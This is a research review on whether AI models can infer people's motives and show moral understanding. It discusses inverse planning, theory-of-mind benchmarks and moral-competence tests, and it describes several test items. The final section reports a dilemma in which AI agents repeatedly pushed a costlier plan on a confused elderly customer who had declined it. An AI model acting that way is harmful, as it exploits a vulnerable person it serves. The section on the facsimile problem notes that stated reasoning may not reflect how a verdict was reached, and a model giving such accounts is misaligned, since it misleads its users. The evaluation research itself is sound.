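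Ullman and colleagues showed twenty adults a large figure and a small one moving around a maze that contained a flower, a tree and sometimes a boulder. The adults judged whether the large figure wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or was trying to help or hinder the small one. Inverse planning correlated with their judgements at 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering. A rival model based on visual cues, such as the distance between the figures, correlated at 0.67 and 0.66. It was slightly better than inverse planning at recognising when the large figure wanted the flower or the tree, but it often failed to distinguish helping from hindering. When the researchers fitted it to scenes without a boulder and tested it on scenes with one, its correlation fell to 0.42.

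In one scene, the small figure was already close to the flower when the large figure pushed it and then left for the tree. Participants took the push as strong evidence of helping, but it was not strong evidence under the model, because the large figure could have saved itself the effort. The model also cannot explain why people help when there is no hope of success, since its helper acts only if the other person has some chance of benefiting. Both failures matter for small favours, which people may value even when they achieve little.

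In these early experiments, the researchers fixed the possible actions and their costs, but everyday life has no such list. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, used language models to propose what else the people in short written stories might have done, and to rate how far each option would satisfy their goals, how much effort it would take and how much it would expose them to each other. A separate inverse-planning model then drew the inferences. If two people share a burrito, observers will probably conclude that they are close, but they are less likely to if the food truck was about to run out.

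To account for this, Chen and colleagues add a cost of discomfort, risk × (1 − I)^γ, where I is how intimate the two people are and γ controls how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort. In this model, letting himself into a customer's empty house might cost the repairer more than letting himself into his mother's, even if the repair took equally long. They report that the model captured people's inferences across six experiments with 1,554 participants.

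The experiments show that a program can reproduce many of the inferences people make about motives, including some about helping. They don't show that those inferences are correct, because the alien in the maze and the people in the stories were invented and had no real motives to check against. Whether the inferences are correct depends on whether people plan roughly as the model assumes.

### The same behaviour fits opposite motives

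AI researchers use a closely related method, inverse reinforcement learning, to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants. They model a person as a reward function, which scores how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

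The repairer might want the customer to be safe and be fairly good at getting what he wants. He might instead want her to fall but reliably do whatever serves that wish worst. Or he might want nothing and simply behave as he does. These three accounts predict the Saturday visit, and everything else he will ever do, equally well. Bayes' rule cannot separate them, because it needs an observation that is more probable under one account than another. Watching him for longer would not help, since the proof assumes the observer already knows what he would do in every situation.

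Preferring the simplest explanation may not rule out the last two accounts, even if they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the values and the planner. Turning the kind repairer into the spiteful bungler takes two changes of sign, one in his values and one in his planner, so the second program is hardly longer than the first. The account of the man who wants nothing needs little more than a program for his behaviour. A realistic account needs more detail, such as how badly the repairer underestimates the time a job will take. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer than the empty account, but only as a conjecture. Their results also assume a programming language in which operations such as changing a sign are short to write.

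Even in ordinary cases, the repairer's motive is hard to infer without knowing what he remembered and expected. If he doesn't come back, he may not care, or he may have forgotten. If he does, he may have expected the job to take half an hour when it took 2.2 hours. An observer who infers his motive from the time the job actually took will conclude that λ was at least 0.42, when 0.1 would have been enough to bring him back. The choice rule allows for random mistakes, but if he underestimates every job, more observations would only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

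### What people assume about each other

Armstrong and Mindermann hold that human observers face the same limit. Yet people judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that nobody could learn them from behaviour alone.

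Inverse-planning models include assumptions that probably help an observer infer a motive. Baker and colleagues assume that effort is costly, that agents mostly choose what serves their goals, and that actions usually have their intended effects. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues add that observers normally treat actions as costs and outcomes as rewards. Observers look for another explanation, such as that the man enjoys carpentry, only when this one fails. People also largely agree about what is pleasant and unpleasant. With these assumptions, an observer can immediately dismiss the explanation that the man wanted his elderly customer to fall but bungled it, because hardly anyone wants that and hardly anyone is so consistently bad at getting what he wants.

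Such assumptions vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, which found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Two observers could therefore agree on everything the repairer did and still disagree about his motive.

Asking him why he acted would not avoid the problem. His answer is more behaviour to interpret, and an observer who believes it assumes that he is honest and knows his own motives. That assumption is often reasonable, but it can be wrong, as it was for the shoppers who gave reasons for choosing between identical stockings.

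The result applies to people and machines alike. Inverse-planning programs can infer motives despite it because researchers build the necessary assumptions in. A language model might learn similar assumptions from its training text, which contains people's explanations of each other's conduct as well as descriptions of it. Relying on those explanations means assuming that they are mostly right, but human observers seem to make much the same assumption. I therefore don't think the result supports the motive claim, the view that a machine cannot identify why someone acted. It does mean that a machine with very different assumptions could watch the repairer all his life and still get his motive wrong.

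### What λ leaves out

Even if the observer's assumptions are right and she correctly estimates that λ is 0.5, she has learned only how much weight the repairer gave to the customer's benefit. Ullman and colleagues put "cares" in quotation marks when they describe their version of this weight. A repairer who is fond of this customer and one who thinks nobody should have to live with dangerous stairs could have the same λ and make the same trip.

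More observations might distinguish these two, because the second would do as much for a customer he disliked. A modeller could also let λ vary with facts about the person who needs help, such as how frail she is or how long he has known her. The model would then show which facts moved him, which is much of what we want to know when we ask for his motivating reason.

It would not show why those facts were worth responding to. The formula takes B as given, so whoever builds the model must already have decided that a safe staircase is good for the customer. It also treats λ as a fact about the repairer, much like the disposition of Quinn's man to turn on radios. If the repairer had a high λ only for customers whose surnames began with M, the model could fit his behaviour just as well, and we would still not know what he saw in helping them.

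## How well language models explain people's motives

An inverse-planning program can work out what the repairer probably wanted because researchers gave it a model of how people plan. Researchers don't give a language model anything like that, so if it can explain motives, it learned to do so by predicting text, with some help from later training on human ratings.

### What predicting text could teach

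Stories are hard to predict without keeping track of what the characters know and want. Suppose a story has got as far as "He drove back on Saturday because". If an earlier sentence mentioned a drill on the landing, the next words may well be about the drill. If that sentence said instead that the customer was unsteady on her feet, the next words are more likely to be about her.

A model that uses such details receives a lower training penalty. In a large set of these stories, the man might go back to help four times out of five and to fetch a tool the rest of the time, with an earlier sentence always showing which. A model that ignores that sentence can do no better than assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 every time, for an average penalty of about 0.50. A model that uses the sentence and assigns 0.95 to the right continuation has an average penalty of about 0.05. Training therefore pushes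 the model towards keeping track of why the man went back, even though no developer programmed in the idea of a motive.

However, a simpler rule might lower the penalty almost as much. A model could learn to predict a forgotten tool whenever a story mentions a tool, without representing what the man wants. That rule would fail if the drill belonged to the customer. To find out what a model has learned, researchers need stories in which the simpler rule gives the wrong answer.

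### The argument over false beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and motives to other people and to use them to explain and predict their behaviour. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about false beliefs, such as one about a character who thinks a bag of popcorn contains chocolate because the label says "chocolate". In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 new tasks of this type. Each task had eight versions, including controls in which the character's belief was true, and a model got credit only if it answered all eight correctly. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children do. Kosinski suggested that the ability might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

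Tomer Ullman replied to an early version of Kosinski's paper with a test involving a transparent bag of popcorn, which GPT-3.5 often treated as opaque. He argued that failures like this should outweigh a high average score.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared language models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and attempts to mislead. It did worse on faux pas, as when a visitor calls the curtains horrible without knowing that her host has just bought them. GPT-4 could tell that the remark was hurtful, but it often declined to say whether the visitor had known about the curtains, since the story didn't state it. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that she had known or not, GPT-4 answered correctly. Its low score came from reluctance to commit to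 an answer, which the original test could not distinguish from a failure to understand the visitor.

### Stating what someone knows and using it

A model may correctly say what a person knows but fail to use this to predict what the person will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested for this gap with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked each model whether Mary was likely to be aware of the mould, and whether she would pay for the chips or report them. They then told the model that she had paid and asked whether that was reasonable. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

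| | Says what the person is aware of | Predicts what the person will do | Judges whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

These models almost always answered correctly that someone like Mary wouldn't know about the mould, but they often predicted that she would report it anyway. Scores as low as 15% on the last question are too low to come from guessing. The models seem to have judged Mary as if she knew what the reader knows. GPT-4o made the same mistake about a neighbour who sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it reasoned that the neighbour would put safety first and call animal control, although he had no way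 of knowing about the snake.

The wording of the last question might explain the low scores, since buying mouldy chips is in one sense a bad choice whether or not Mary knows about the mould. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three of the models, but none of the three models scored above 30%. People answered the questions for 50 of the stories, and their accuracy fell much less from one type of question to the next than the models' did.

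Newer models did not steadily improve. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, almost a year after o1-preview, was about 20 points worse at predicting behaviour. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, and there seem to be no published SimpleToM scores for the leading models of 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *DialToM* (2026), which tested 14 models on inferring a speaker's state of mind from a conversation and on forecasting where that state would take the conversation. Every model showed a statistically significant gap between the two tasks in all three domains. On a scale from 0 (no gap) to 1 (the largest possible gap), Gemini 3 Pro scored between 0.24 and 0.33 and DeepSeek V3 scored about 0.9. A small gap can also mean that a model did badly at both tasks, as Llama 3.1 8B did in one domain, where its gap was 0.11.

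The same mistake would distort a model's account of the repairer. If the customer's son had already mended the rail and told nobody, a model that relied on what the reader knows, rather than what the repairer knows, would predict that the repairer would stay at home. When the repairer came anyway, the model would have to give some other motive for the visit, even though he came to keep the customer safe.

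In all of these tests, the researchers decided which belief or state of mind to ask about. *OmniToM* has a harder first stage, in which a model must read a story and list what each character believes. The best of nine models scored 57.7% on a measure that penalises both missing beliefs and wrong ones. When the models were given the list of beliefs and only had to classify them, the best accuracy was 86.0%. Most of their errors were about what each character could have known. The lower score at the first stage gives some support to Chida's view that AI tools are worse at noticing what matters than at handling what someone has already pointed out.

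### Why did Dr Bauer report his colleague?

Explaining why people act requires knowing their motives as well as their beliefs. The most relevant tests of motives use a story from an experiment by Brotzeller and colleagues. A physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services the colleague never provided. Bauer either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Participants rate on a six-point scale how much Bauer wanted to follow a moral obligation, help others, benefit himself or harm others.

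Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, gave the story to five models that were older by then (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b) and compared their ratings with those of two groups of 125 and 742 people. The models' ratings broadly matched people's on when Bauer showed the best character, but differed on his motives. In the smaller group, people rated his desire to help others about the same whether he reported the fraud or kept quiet, a difference of −0.01 points. All five models rated this desire higher when he reported it, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also rated him as more hostile when he reported the fraud, by 0.66 points, while the change in the models' hostility ratings ranged from −0.38 to +0.49.

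When people thought that Bauer wanted to harm his colleague, they also tended to think less of his character. This link was weaker in four of the five models. The models were also less sensitive to context. The larger group of people read a version saying that the events happened some time ago and that the reader had only heard about them. This group rated Bauer's sense of duty 0.34 points lower than the other group did. The models' ratings differed by at most 0.07 points between the same two versions. The two groups of people also differed in age and in how the researchers recruited them, so the wording may not explain the difference in their ratings.

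Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, repeated the test in October 2026 with four current models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When Bauer reported the fraud, all four rated him as keener to help than people did, by 0.59 to 1.59 points, and as less hostile, by 0.08 to 1.71 points. The smallest difference hardly matters, but the direction was the same for every model and every way of reporting. Three of the four answered without writing out their reasoning, so they might do better if they reasoned first.

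Asking a model to rate motives can suggest ones it would never have mentioned, so Wu and Shi also looked at free-text explanations. In a similar story, an insurance employee called Stephan learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. In the original experiment, 201 people wrote why they thought he acted as he did. Wu and Shi had Gemma 4 12B, a small model that anyone can download, complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version of the story.

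| Motive named | People | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Duty, when he reported internally or to the regulator | 72–74% | 35% |
| Concern for others, when he reported internally | 49% | 87% |
| Self-interest, when he kept quiet | 81% | 100% |
| Harming or embarrassing his colleagues, in any version | 8.5–16.3% | 0–1% |

Gemma's answers almost never included the motive that Stephan wanted to get back at his colleagues. But when Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave him a grudge, 55% to 93% of the answers included a hostile motive. To check whether any added sentence would have this effect, they also tried one about Stephan moving an armchair in his apartment, and the share stayed between 0% and 7%.

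Some of the difference between Gemma and people may come from the format. "Because he wanted to" leads more naturally to "protect the customers" than to "do his duty", and people were not given that sentence to complete. Wu and Shi also counted only the first sentence of each of Gemma's answers, which left little room for a second motive. The format explains the missing malice less easily, since "get back at them" also fits the sentence and Gemma wrote such things when given a reason to.

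Gemma changed its explanation when a relevant fact changed and mostly kept it when an irrelevant one did, which is evidence against the view that a model gives the same charitable explanation every time. But stating a grudge comes close to stating the motive. The repairer's case requires a longer inference than any in the Stephan experiment, because an observer has to use who would hear about the visit to infer whether he wanted a good reputation.

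The models' charitable explanations are also a bias only by comparison with people's explanations. Bauer and Stephan are invented, so nobody can check their motives, and people may be too ready to suspect whistleblowers. Wu and Dreher list several possible causes of the difference, including the models' training text, their later training on human preferences and how they use a rating scale. Storytelling conventions may contribute too, because an author who wants readers to suspect a grudge usually mentions one. A model with this tendency would probably explain most small favours correctly, since people often help out of concern. It would do worse with the repairer who hopes for more paid work and says nothing about it.

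Wu and Shi compare the habit to a finding by Ryan Liu and colleagues that language models assume people choose more rationally than they do. If the repairer had simply misjudged how long the job would take, a model that assumed he had chosen rationally would overestimate how much he cared.

Both studies had Wu as lead author and used the same story about Bauer, so they are not independent. Reporting fraud may also be a physician's duty, so the story tells us little about how models explain good acts that go beyond duty.

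### A test built on the stair rail

There seems to be no published test that isolates people's motives for doing more than duty requires. Research on models and altruism includes *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), but that paper concerns how much models themselves give away in economic games. A model could be generous in such a game without being able to explain why a person was, or could explain the person's generosity without being generous itself.

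The repairer's case could make a suitable test. The basic story would have to rule out a duty by stating that he had promised nothing, had left the rail no worse than before and had given the customer no reason to expect him back. Researchers would first ask a group of people whether he had to go back, and keep the story only if nearly all of them said no.

They would then write pairs of versions that differ in one detail.

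| What differs | First version | Second version | What should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will know | The customer will be at home | The customer is away, and he knows she will credit her son | A wish for a good reputation becomes less likely |
| Who benefits | The customer uses the stairs every day | She has moved out, and he is about to rent the house himself | Concern for her becomes less likely and self-interest more likely |
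| What he knows | Her son mended the rail on Friday and told nobody | Her son mended the rail on Friday and told him | Concern for her safety no longer explains the trip |
| Nothing relevant | It rained on Friday | It was dry on Friday | Nothing |

For each version, a model would write its own explanation of why he went and then rate several possible motives. In a separate conversation, it would get a version that stops on Friday night and predict whether he will go. If it answers that he doesn't know the rail is mended but predicts that he will stay at home, it shows the gap that Gu and colleagues found.

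The researchers should score the change within each pair, so that a model that always says he cared about the customer gets no credit. A model that rated at random would get the direction of change right on all three relevant pairs about one time in eight, so the test would need many such stories, about different people and favours.

The size of the change in a model's ratings also matters, and researchers would have to compare it with the change in people's ratings. Since people will disagree about how much the repairer cares for his reputation, the aim would be for the model's ratings to shift about as much as theirs do on average. Each participant should read only one version, because anyone who saw both would notice which detail the researchers had altered. The models should likewise see each version in a fresh conversation.

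A harder version could mention the crucial detail, the son's Friday visit, in only half a sentence of a two-page account of the customer's week. This would test whether the model can notice the detail as well as reason about it.

### When a model has seen the story before

A model may do well on a published test because its training text included the test or something very like it. Researchers call this contamination. Kosinski wrote new tasks to avoid it, but they followed a pattern that psychologists have discussed in print for decades. Gu and colleagues examined results by topic for GPT-4o and two other models, and found that these models judged behaviour somewhat better when the story involved a misleading container, as the popcorn story does. They suggest that the resemblance to the classic test may have helped.

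Familiarity with a story can also cause a model to fail. If the popcorn story appeared hundreds of times in its training data, the model may give the usual answer even though the bag is now transparent. Ullman's result is therefore evidence that GPT-3.5 relied on a familiar pattern, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a story unlike any in its training data.

GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 3,600 candidate stories for SimpleToM, and the researchers kept those that all three human checkers judged sound. A model might find its own stories easier than stories written by people. Contamination, where test stories appear in a model's training data, would raise scores, so it cannot explain why GPT-5 did so badly at judging behaviour a year after the first version of the test appeared. The repairer test would need stories that are kept private, which rules out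 the stair-rail case as written in this report.

### Ability and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker is able to do, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may garble a sentence without having forgotten any grammar. GPT-4's trouble with faux pas looks like a failure of performance, since it gave the right answer when the question was changed.

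The gap in SimpleToM is harder to classify. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what the person knew, its score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% for predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% for judging behaviour. When they also told it to think carefully about what each person was aware of, it averaged 97.1% across all three types of question. The model could evidently connect what people know with what they do.

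However, part of the improvement came from the reminder telling the model which fact mattered. General advice to think step by step helped much less, leaving the score for judging behaviour at 39.4%. Someone who asks a chatbot why their repairer came back is unlikely to remind it first of what he did and did not know.

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) investigated whether language models lack an ability or fail to use one they have. They tested three small models. For one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, a reminder raised the accuracy of its predictions about behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%, and adding brief training on a related question with its answer raised it to 69.7%. Putting a solved example in the prompt instead also improved the model's predictions, but lowered its score for judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues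 conclude that ordinary testing understates what the models can achieve. They add that neither the improvement nor the remaining errors prove whether the models had the knowledge all along.

Their results also show how much a score depends on the procedure. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.6% for judgement when Gu and colleagues tested it on the same stories, twice its score in the later study. This may be partly because Saxena and colleagues took the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability instead of having it write one out. A difference of a few points between two models in a table like the one above may therefore mean very little.

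The claim that a machine *cannot* identify why a person acted is about ability rather than performance, so a model that succeeds with a reminder is evidence against it. Functional competence is a higher standard. It requires getting motives right across a wide range of cases, and a model that needs a separate hint for each story doesn't meet it. On present evidence, language models can often explain a motive when the story makes the relevant facts prominent, but are much less dependable when they have to use those facts without prompting.

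### Holding models to standards that people would not meet

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that researchers who test language models are prone to anthropocentric bias. In one form, researchers take a model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability, overlooking other obstacles, such as an odd answer format, that they would look for if a person had failed. In another, they dismiss a model's successful method because people don't use it. Millière and Rathkopf also object to comparisons in which people get instructions or practice and models get neither.

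In their study of motives, Wu and Shi kept only the human participants who passed an attention check and correctly answered two questions about the story. This is normal practice in psychology, but it means that they compared the models with people who had read carefully, while a model that misread the story would have stayed in the average.

The human results for SimpleToM may also look better than they should, because the researchers kept a story only if three people agreed about what the character would do with and without the crucial information. This removed the stories that people found confusing. People also do not always use what they know about each other. Gu and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Ian Apperly in which participants make many mistakes when following instructions from someone who cannot see all the objects the participants can see.

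None of this explains the models' failure on the mouldy chips question. People did well on the same questions without reminders, and a customer paying for chips that look fine is not a trick scenario. The charge of bias is stronger against Ullman's rule that failures should outweigh average success. Applied to people, the rule would imply that participants in the seizure experiment did not understand helping, because they failed to see that the presence of others had influenced them.

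Bias can also enter when researchers treat the human answer as the correct one. If most people who report a colleague's fraud bear him no ill will, the models were more accurate about Bauer than the participants were. To check this, researchers would need real cases with evidence of the person's motive beyond an observer's opinion, such as a private letter from the time or what the person did when a reward was no longer possible. Few real favours leave such evidence, and a test based on those that do would exclude favours that only the helper knew about.

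## Whether models can tell duty from generosity and say why an act was good

A model that says the repairer went back because the customer might fall has correctly named his motivating reason. According to the goodness claim, it still doesn't understand why her safety was a good reason to give up part of a Saturday. Going back was good because it made her stairs safe, and it was generous because nothing obliged him to do it. A model could grasp one of these points and miss the other, just as a person might see that the visit was good but think the repairer owed it to her.

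### What it takes to understand why an act was good

The philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes knowing why an act is right or wrong from understanding why. If a mother tells her child that going back was good because the customer might have fallen, the child knows why it was good. On Hills's account, the child understands why only if she also has a group of related abilities. The table presents these abilities as questions about the stair rail.

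| Ability | Question |
|---|---|
| Following someone else's explanation | A neighbour says, "It was good of him, because she might have fallen, but he could have stayed at home." What would show that the neighbour was wrong? |
| Explaining in one's own words | Why was it good of him to go back? |
| Drawing the conclusion from the reasons | The rail is loose, she is unsteady on her feet, and he has promised nothing. Would it be good to go back? Would it be wrong not to? |
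| Judging a similar case when the reasons change | On his first visit, he took out the screws that held the rail. Is going back still a favour? |
| Finding the reasons for a given conclusion | Suppose he did owe her the visit. What might have happened earlier? |

The last question has several good answers. One is that he had promised to return. A model that could give some of these answers and explain why they matter would understand a good deal about how a favour can become a duty.

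Philosophers in this debate mostly discuss why acts are right or wrong, and neither word quite fits a favour. Dishaw's alternative in *The Object of Moral Understanding* fits better. He argues that moral understanding can be about how a fact supports an action. Here, that means seeing how the danger to the customer counts in favour of going back, which someone could do without first deciding whether the visit was a duty.

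Many people find it odd to take another person's word on a moral question. One explanation that *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses is that we should use our own moral understanding instead. This matters for language models because they get most of what they know about kindness from people's writing. A model that calls the visit kind only because people call such visits kind is like the child who took her mother's word for it. But the child can later judge cases her mother never mentioned, and if a model can do that too, it is no longer just repeating what it was told.

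Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, thinks Hills's account is too narrow. For Sliwa, moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and explaining is not central to it. *Idealization in Moral Understanding* points out that, on this view, a gut feeling that something is wrong can count as moral understanding. The repairer may be an example. He might see at once that the loose rail matters but be very bad at explaining why, while a chatbot explains it well.

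Sliwa's view makes it easier for people who struggle to explain themselves to count as having moral understanding, but it may make it harder for machines. She objects that Hills cannot account for the importance of first-person experience. Someone who has nursed a parent after a fall may understand better why a loose stair rail matters than someone who, like a language model, has only read about falls.

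Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, also treats understanding as a kind of knowledge. On this view, understanding why an act is wrong means knowing why it is wrong, and people can understand more or less deeply. The child who trusts her mother therefore already understands a little. Hills would say that she doesn't yet understand, but both would expect her to answer more of the questions in the table as her understanding improves. The dispute therefore affects what researchers should call the result of a test more than how they should test a model.

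### Moral performance and moral competence

Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a paper in *Nature* in 2026 on how to test models for moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, describes it through an interview with co-author Joshua May, a philosopher. The paper distinguishes moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for the right reasons. May says that people often prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, but this is evidence only of performance. The difference matters because a system that responds to the right considerations is more likely to get new cases right, for instance when it helps allocate organs for transplant.

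The main obstacle is the facsimile problem. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) explains that nothing in how language models are built guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in the answer. A model could write that the visit was generous because the repairer had promised nothing, even if the missing promise had no effect on its verdict. The standard moral puzzles are also in the models' training data, and this contamination makes such a mismatch harder to detect.

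Haas and colleagues therefore want adversarial questions, which are new to the model and designed to be unanswerable by imitation alone. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that relied on familiar stories about families would probably struggle with it.

They also point out that models are brittle. In one case, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Researchers should therefore ask each question in several forms and vary both details that matter morally and details that don't. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, whereas telling the lie on a Tuesday instead of a Monday makes no difference.

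Moral standards also vary between cultures, and Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can solve this. They suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may require an international effort. Generosity makes the problem worse, because two communities could agree that helping an elderly neighbour is good but disagree about whether it is optional.

May doesn't believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. His view of current systems goes further than his complaint that researchers lack suitable tests. If nobody can yet test for moral competence, it is as hard to show that a system lacks it as to show that a system has it.

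### Picking out what matters

Kilov and colleagues compared six models with people on five parts of moral competence. In their first experiment, the models and 22 members of the public responded to twelve stories from published research. Another 590 people then looked at pairs of responses and chose the better one on each part. The second experiment used twelve new stories that included irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. It added responses from professional philosophers.

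The researchers used these choices to give each model a score, s, with the human responses fixed at 0. Under their statistical model, a judge prefers the model's response to the human one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−s)). The table converts their scores for identifying what matters morally into these probabilities.

| | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
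| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

With the published stories, no model did significantly worse than people on any part. With the new stories, three models did worse than people at identifying the morally important facts, and two of those also did worse at weighing them. The models still gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people did. They seem to have had more trouble finding the important facts than reasoning from them.

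The differences are modest, and the human responses were better than average because the researchers chose the best of several for each story, but used each model's first response. This selection cannot easily explain the change between experiments, since it was the same in both. But the stories in the second experiment were new to the models and full of distractions, so the results don't show which of these caused the trouble. Also, most judges in the first experiment lived in North America, while most in the second lived in Britain.

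The judges' standards are another difficulty. They rated the philosophers no higher than the other people, which may mean that philosophers are no better at this or that the judges couldn't tell. On average, about 73% of the judges of each pair agreed with the majority, compared with the roughly 64% expected if eight judges had tossed coins, so they agreed only modestly more than chance. All six models are also old by now.

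Kilov and colleagues object to prepackaged cases, in which writers leave out irrelevant facts, use words such as "steal" or "save", and end with an explicit dilemma. Readers also assume that anything in a short story is there for a reason. The stair rail story is open to the same objection. Saying that the repairer started the job "as a favour" and came back "unpaid" nearly tells the model that he was being generous. A harder version would describe what he said to the customer on the first visit and leave the model to notice that he promised nothing.

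### Do the tests underrate the models?

Seth Lazar, one of the researchers behind that study, has since argued that such tests can make models look worse than they are. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) re-examines a test called MoReBench. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) presents the test as a measure of the reasoning behind moral answers. For each dilemma, people with philosophical training wrote a list of points that a good answer should make. A language model then checks whether another model's answer makes each point. Strong models score only about 60% to 75%.

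Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed everything relevant, while the models wrote an ordinary answer, and a good answer may leave out a relevant point. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write lists too. On 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89% of the points in the philosophers' lists, compared with 71% for its ordinary answers. Even Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% with its lists and 54% with its answers.

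They also argue that many of the philosophers' points were too specific. MoReBench's own instructions require each point to be something most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the points failed this requirement and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

This is a good reason not to treat 70% as a failing score, especially since nobody has measured how people would score on the ordinary task. But the small models did suspiciously well. Llama 3.1 8B's lists covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did, and after the rewriting Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0%, within one percentage point of GPT-5.4. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that small models already know a lot about morality. It may also mean that a list can match many points just by covering what matters in most dilemmas, such as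 who is affected and what could go wrong. Researchers could check this by comparing the philosophers' points with a list that a model wrote for a different dilemma.

Some of the extra demands in the philosophers' points may also be worth keeping. When Zhu and Lazar compared points on the same subject, they found that the philosophers sometimes required an answer to explain how a consideration affects the overall reasoning, not just mention it. In the repairer's case, an answer would have to explain why the customer's safety was a good enough reason to give up part of a Saturday. On Hills's account, only the explanation would be much evidence of understanding.

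The models also listed relevant points that the philosophers had missed. In 100 dilemmas selected because the philosophers' lists seemed to contain the most unique points, the models still listed 5,748 unique points, compared with the philosophers' 2,542. However, 2,559 of the models' points concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the problem, such as giving a balanced view or suggesting next steps. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of this may not count as moral content. The philosophers listed 101 points about general duties or rights that the models had missed, while the models listed 31 that the philosophers had missed. These points are a small part of the total, and another language model did the sorting, but they bear most closely on what the repairer owed.

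These results are compatible with those of Kilov and colleagues. A long list can cover nearly everything that matters and still include much that doesn't, so we can learn little from Zhu and Lazar's first result about whether a model can pick out the important facts. Their dilemmas were also carefully edited, and they grant that a model could write good lists and still fail in a messier setting. Some of the models they tested, such as Claude Opus 4.6, were newer than any that Kilov and colleagues tested, and we don't yet know how such models would do on stories full of distractions.

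### Whether the reasons settle the verdict

Someone who understands why the visit was a favour should call it a favour however the story is worded. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tests for this consistency. Nine models played an AI agent in three dilemmas and had to choose whether to act. In one, the agent could recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who had already turned it down because of the cost. The researchers worded each dilemma in five ways, keeping the morally relevant facts the same, and also varied its seriousness across five levels. For the elderly customer, the extra cost ranged from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension. They ran each combination 100 times.

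Rewording alone sometimes changed what the models did. At one level of seriousness in one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always took the action under one wording and almost never under another, a difference of 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a difference of more than 50 points in at least one such case.

The models responded more sensibly to the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the plan to the elderly customer in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dilemma, raising the stakes moved decisions fairly consistently in one direction or left them unchanged. A model that never changes its decision also passes this check, so passing is weaker evidence than it may appear. The method uses no human comparison, so it doesn't show how much rewording would sway people.

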